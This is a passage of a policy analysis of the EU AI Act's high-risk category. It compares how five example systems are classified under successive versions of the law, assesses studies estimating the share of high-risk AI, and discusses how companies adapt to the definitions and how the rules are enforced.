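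The post is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027. The European Commission says in *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* that it checked for conflicts of interest beforehand and that Snabe will suspend his roles at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai. The announcement does not mention suspending the Siemens chairmanship. According to The Next Web, the Commission has not published its assessment.

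Four campaign groups, including Transparency International EU, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They also pointed to Snabe's seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power to data centres, and the investment fund Temasek. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). The case concerns the EU's staff rules and its rules on special advisers (European Ombudsman, 2026, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*).

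The appointment came after negotiators had reached the deal, so it cannot explain the outcome. It matters more for the Commission's next decisions, because the envoy's tasks include advising on how to reconcile innovation with EU legislation. During his term, the Commission must prepare the new AI requirements for machinery and decide which duties to limit for other products.

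## How each version of the law treats the same five systems

The table below classifies the same five products under each text. Small details can change the result, so it assumes the following:

- The hiring tool scores job applicants by logistic regression, using answers they type into a form. Recruiters see a ranked list.
- The insurance model uses machine learning to set each customer's premium at a large health insurer.
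- The recommender picks videos made by users, on a platform that the Commission has designated as very large.
- The chat model writes, translates and codes. Its developer used slightly fewer than 10^25 operations to train it.
- The forklift brake uses machine learning to detect people, and machinery law requires an outside body to assess it.

| System | Commission proposal, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 | Amended Act, 2026 |
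|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk | Disputed: high-risk, or not AI at all | Disputed, as in 2024 |
| Insurance model | Not high-risk | High-risk | Disputed: high-risk if setting a price decides eligibility | High-risk | High-risk |
| Video recommender | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Chat model | No duties as a model | Some high-risk duties, with details to follow, unless the developer rules out high-risk uses | Duties for foundation models | Basic duties for general-purpose models | As in 2024 |
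| Forklift brake | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk in name, but the duties must come from machinery law |

Parliament's text was the widest. It would have applied duties to four of the five systems, and arguably to the fifth, the insurance model. Under the amended Act, only the insurance model is clearly subject to the AI Act's own high-risk duties. The five systems are borderline cases, so they make the law look narrower than it is. A CV ranker built on a neural network, for example, would have been high-risk under every version.

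### The words that decide each case

The hiring tool uses logistic regression, so its status depends on whether the definition of an AI system covers that technique. The first three texts covered it. Since 2024 a system has had to "infer" to count as AI, and banks and civil liberties campaigners disagree about whether the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude logistic regression. The dispute began with credit scoring, but the definition applies to every use, so an exclusion that banks wanted would also exempt the hiring tool from the high-risk rules. The provider could not use the Article 6(3) exemption instead, because the tool profiles applicants.

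Few hiring products may benefit in practice. The regression in this example needs no other model because applicants fill in a form. If a language model first read their CVs and turned them into numbers, the combination would probably be an AI system, even under the banks' interpretation.

The insurance model's classification depends on the wording of Annex III, which covers "risk assessment and pricing" in the Council's text and the Act, but eligibility in Parliament's text. If the insurer used a generalised linear model instead, the system's status would be as disputed as the hiring tool's.

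The recommender was high-risk only under Parliament's entry on social media. The ban on manipulation was never likely to affect it much. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) saw only a small chance that the 2021 ban on subliminal techniques would influence how companies design recommender systems. The final ban covers more techniques but requires significant harm, which would be hard to prove for an ordinary video feed. Siegmann and Anderljung also suggested that the EU's two laws on online platforms could affect large technology companies' use of AI more than the AI Act would, which now looks right for recommender systems.

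The chat model has gone from no duties to the basic set for general-purpose models. The duties for systemic risk would also apply if the model were trained a little more or if the Commission designated it. In every version, a company that turns the model into a chatbot must make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

The Act's direct duties no longer apply to the forklift brake because legislators moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, not because of the new definition of a safety component. Road vehicles were already in Section B in 2024, so an emergency brake in a car was exempt from these duties two years before the same technology in a forklift. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) quotes BMW as asking whether regulating a brake assistant under the AI Act as well would make it safer or only create uncertainty. BMW also considered the Act's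 definition of a safety component broader than the one in vehicle law.

Without the assumed requirement for an outside assessment, the brake would not have been high-risk under the product route in any column. *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, points out that not every machine with AI needed such an assessment under the old Machinery Directive. Some that did not may need one under the regulation replacing it.

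### Estimates of the high-risk share

The best-known estimate, published by the Commission in 2021, is that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The Commission assumed this range to calculate costs, without having classified any real systems. It reasoned that the category was meant for exceptional cases, and legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. It put the maximum cost of compliance at about €3 billion if the rules covered every AI application, and at €100 million to €500 million for the high-risk share. If that share were 25%, the same method would give €750 million.

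Researchers who classified real systems found higher shares.

| Estimate | What it covers | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | An assumption about all AI applications | 5% to 15% | Not estimated |
| appliedAI, 2023 | More than 100 AI systems used in companies | 18% | 40% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | 628 German AI start-ups, each classified by its riskiest use | 23% | 11% |

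The 2023 figures come from appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), which used the drafts then under negotiation. The share of high-risk systems in its sample could have been from 18%, if none of the unclear systems were high-risk, to 58%, if all of them were. appliedAI lists critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement among the areas where classification was unclear. Bavaria's digital ministry contributed a foreword.

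The same ministry funded the 2026 study through a programme that helps companies comply with the Act. The researchers collected descriptions of 2,451 AI uses from the start-ups' websites and product materials and classified them with the help of a language model. Legal experts reviewed the results. The appliedAI Institute for Europe reports that 142 of 559 start-ups, or 25.4%, were high-risk. This excludes 69 start-ups that the researchers could not classify. Including them in the total lowers the share to 23%, but it would be 34% if all 69 turned out to be high-risk.

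One unclear case was software that predicts battery behaviour. It could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in a power grid, but it was unclear from the company's description whether it does. Another was a motion-tracking system for sports clubs and clinics that may or may not be able to identify individuals. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 might resolve some such cases, since they contain examples from various sectors, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

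The Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute measured a share of firms, so the institute's conclusion that the estimate does not apply to German AI start-ups is too strong. The start-ups had about four AI uses each, and one high-risk use was enough to make a firm high-risk. If each of the 142 high-risk firms had only one such use, 5.8% of the 2,451 uses would be high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. The real share is probably higher, since some firms must have several, but the published totals do not show that it exceeds 15%.

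Two other choices probably raised the count. The researchers did not consider whether any system might qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. They also gave autonomous driving as an example of a high-risk use, although most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to road vehicles. But company websites are marketing material and may leave out uses that would worry a regulator. Few companies would advertise a prohibited practice, and the study found no start-up with one.

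Larger collections have similar problems. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) contains 641 AI systems, the first 106 of them from a project with Germany's economics ministry. The systems are mainly industrial and disproportionately German. The analysis also dates from 2023, before the exemption took its final form, as the institute warns.

The only comparable exercise for the public sector covers the EU's own institutions. In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asked them to report AI systems that might be high-risk. They reported more than 100 systems in use or development, with the high-risk uses concentrated in security and justice, and in recruitment, according to the EDPS's *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026). Participation was voluntary, so an institution could have left out a system that might embarrass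 it.

None of these studies covers a representative sample of AI in the EU. Better figures may come once providers have to register their high-risk systems, but the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's research service.

### What a share of systems cannot show

Even an accurate percentage would be a poor measure of harm. If a country has 100 AI systems and ten are high-risk, each of the ten counts as 1%, whether it scores three million loan applicants a year or ranks 40 candidates for a small firm. The video recommender is among the other 90, although it may influence what tens of millions of people watch every day.

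The count also depends on what someone treats as one system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. In one example, a vendor offers airports two face recognition systems that use the same underlying models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and has a different interface. A researcher could reasonably count these as one system or two. In another example, a provider licenses a hospital triage program to twelve institutions, and one hospital's engineers then modify it. Counting installations instead of products would give very different percentages.

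A count of systems in the EU also leaves out effects abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some companies to sell the EU version of a product elsewhere, because maintaining two versions costs money. They considered this particularly likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They made this forecast in 2022, before later texts changed what the category covers.

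### How companies adapt to the definitions

A definition also changes what companies build and how they describe it. The best evidence comes from Hacker and colleagues, who interviewed 15 companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks.

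Some companies said they limited or avoided high-risk AI even when this meant losing business. Interviewees also described firms that postponed compliance until there was an authority to enforce the rules. According to Hacker and colleagues, others put off a definite classification until the rules became clearer and made their products seem less regulated, sometimes by relying on distinctions that the Act does not contain.

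These accounts are plausible, but they do not show how common such behaviour is. The sample was small, and the researchers chose participants for variety, not to represent the market. Companies that want lighter rules also have a reason to emphasise the products they have given up.

Companies can avoid the high-risk label by making their systems safer, which a good definition should encourage. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of software that plans work shifts. It may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers, but could easily become high-risk if it uses characteristics of individual employees. A company that removes the employee data to avoid the rules also removes much of the danger.

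Relabelling an AI system does not make it less dangerous. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out in 2021 that sellers of digital products often disguise their real market, for instance by marketing software for stalking a partner as a child tracker. An AI company could similarly describe a tool for rejecting job applicants as a general text analyser. Changing the method might not reduce the danger either. If a recruitment company replaced its neural network with logistic regression, and the exclusion in the guidelines held, it could reject the same people without any duty to check its data.

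Even an honest company can sometimes find the line hard to draw. Tiplu, a German maker of hospital software, has a tool that uses a language model to write medical letters. Tiplu's head of compliance told Hacker and colleagues that the tool was not a medical device because it only supports documentation. That may well be correct, but a hospital that came to rely on the letters for treatment decisions would be putting the tool to a riskier use than its description suggests.

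Registration helps expose doubtful claims to the Article 6(3) exemption. The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, warned that without registration, providers would be tempted to claim the exemption without good reason. The database does not help with the hiring tool, because a provider that decides its product is not AI does not have to register it.

### Standards, authorities and other laws

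Even a system that is clearly high-risk may change little if nobody knows what compliance requires. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure for a hiring tool. Technical standards are supposed to fill such gaps. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, told Hacker and colleagues that programmers know what to do with a standard but not with a law. One small legal technology company feared huge legal costs if the standards came too late. The postponement to December 2027 gives the standards bodies more time but leaves job applicants without the Act's protection for longer.

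Enforcement depends on staff, and in 2021 the Commission expected each member state to need 1 to 25 full-time employees to supervise the rules. Even 25 would be few for a large country where a quarter of AI start-ups may have high-risk systems.

The EDPS, the EU's supervisor, has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It expects to oversee hundreds of AI systems at about 80 institutions and names staff, technical infrastructure and budget among its main challenges. It must also assess some systems before use and police them afterwards, so it has promised measures to keep the two roles independent. Some systems run at an EU agency but use data from member states, which raises legal questions about who supervises what.

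Weak enforcement gives companies that ignore the Act an advantage over those that comply. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment technology company, said that firms which take the Act seriously must invest heavily while others ignore it. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group, expected staff shortages to cause a "de facto enforcement moratorium". He still opposed a formal delay, because authorities could then do nothing even about deliberate and serious violations.

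How much difference the high-risk label makes depends on what other laws already require. The German online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with the risk management rules that German banks already follow. Tiplu said that human oversight was the only really new element for a medical software company. Both claims come from the companies themselves. Similar paperwork can also serve different purposes, since banking rules mainly protect the bank and its depositors from bad loans, while the AI Act is supposed to protect the applicant from an unfair refusal. Still, the label probably adds most in fields such as recruitment, where no specialist supervisor checks the software before an employer uses it.

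Data protection law can also make it harder to test a system for bias. A provider that wants to know whether its hiring tool marks down ethnic minorities needs data on ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The AI Act lets providers use such data to detect bias, under strict conditions. The European Digital SME Alliance told Hacker and colleagues that small firms lacked clear guidance on how to comply with both laws, and might be unable to prove that their products were fair even if they wanted to.
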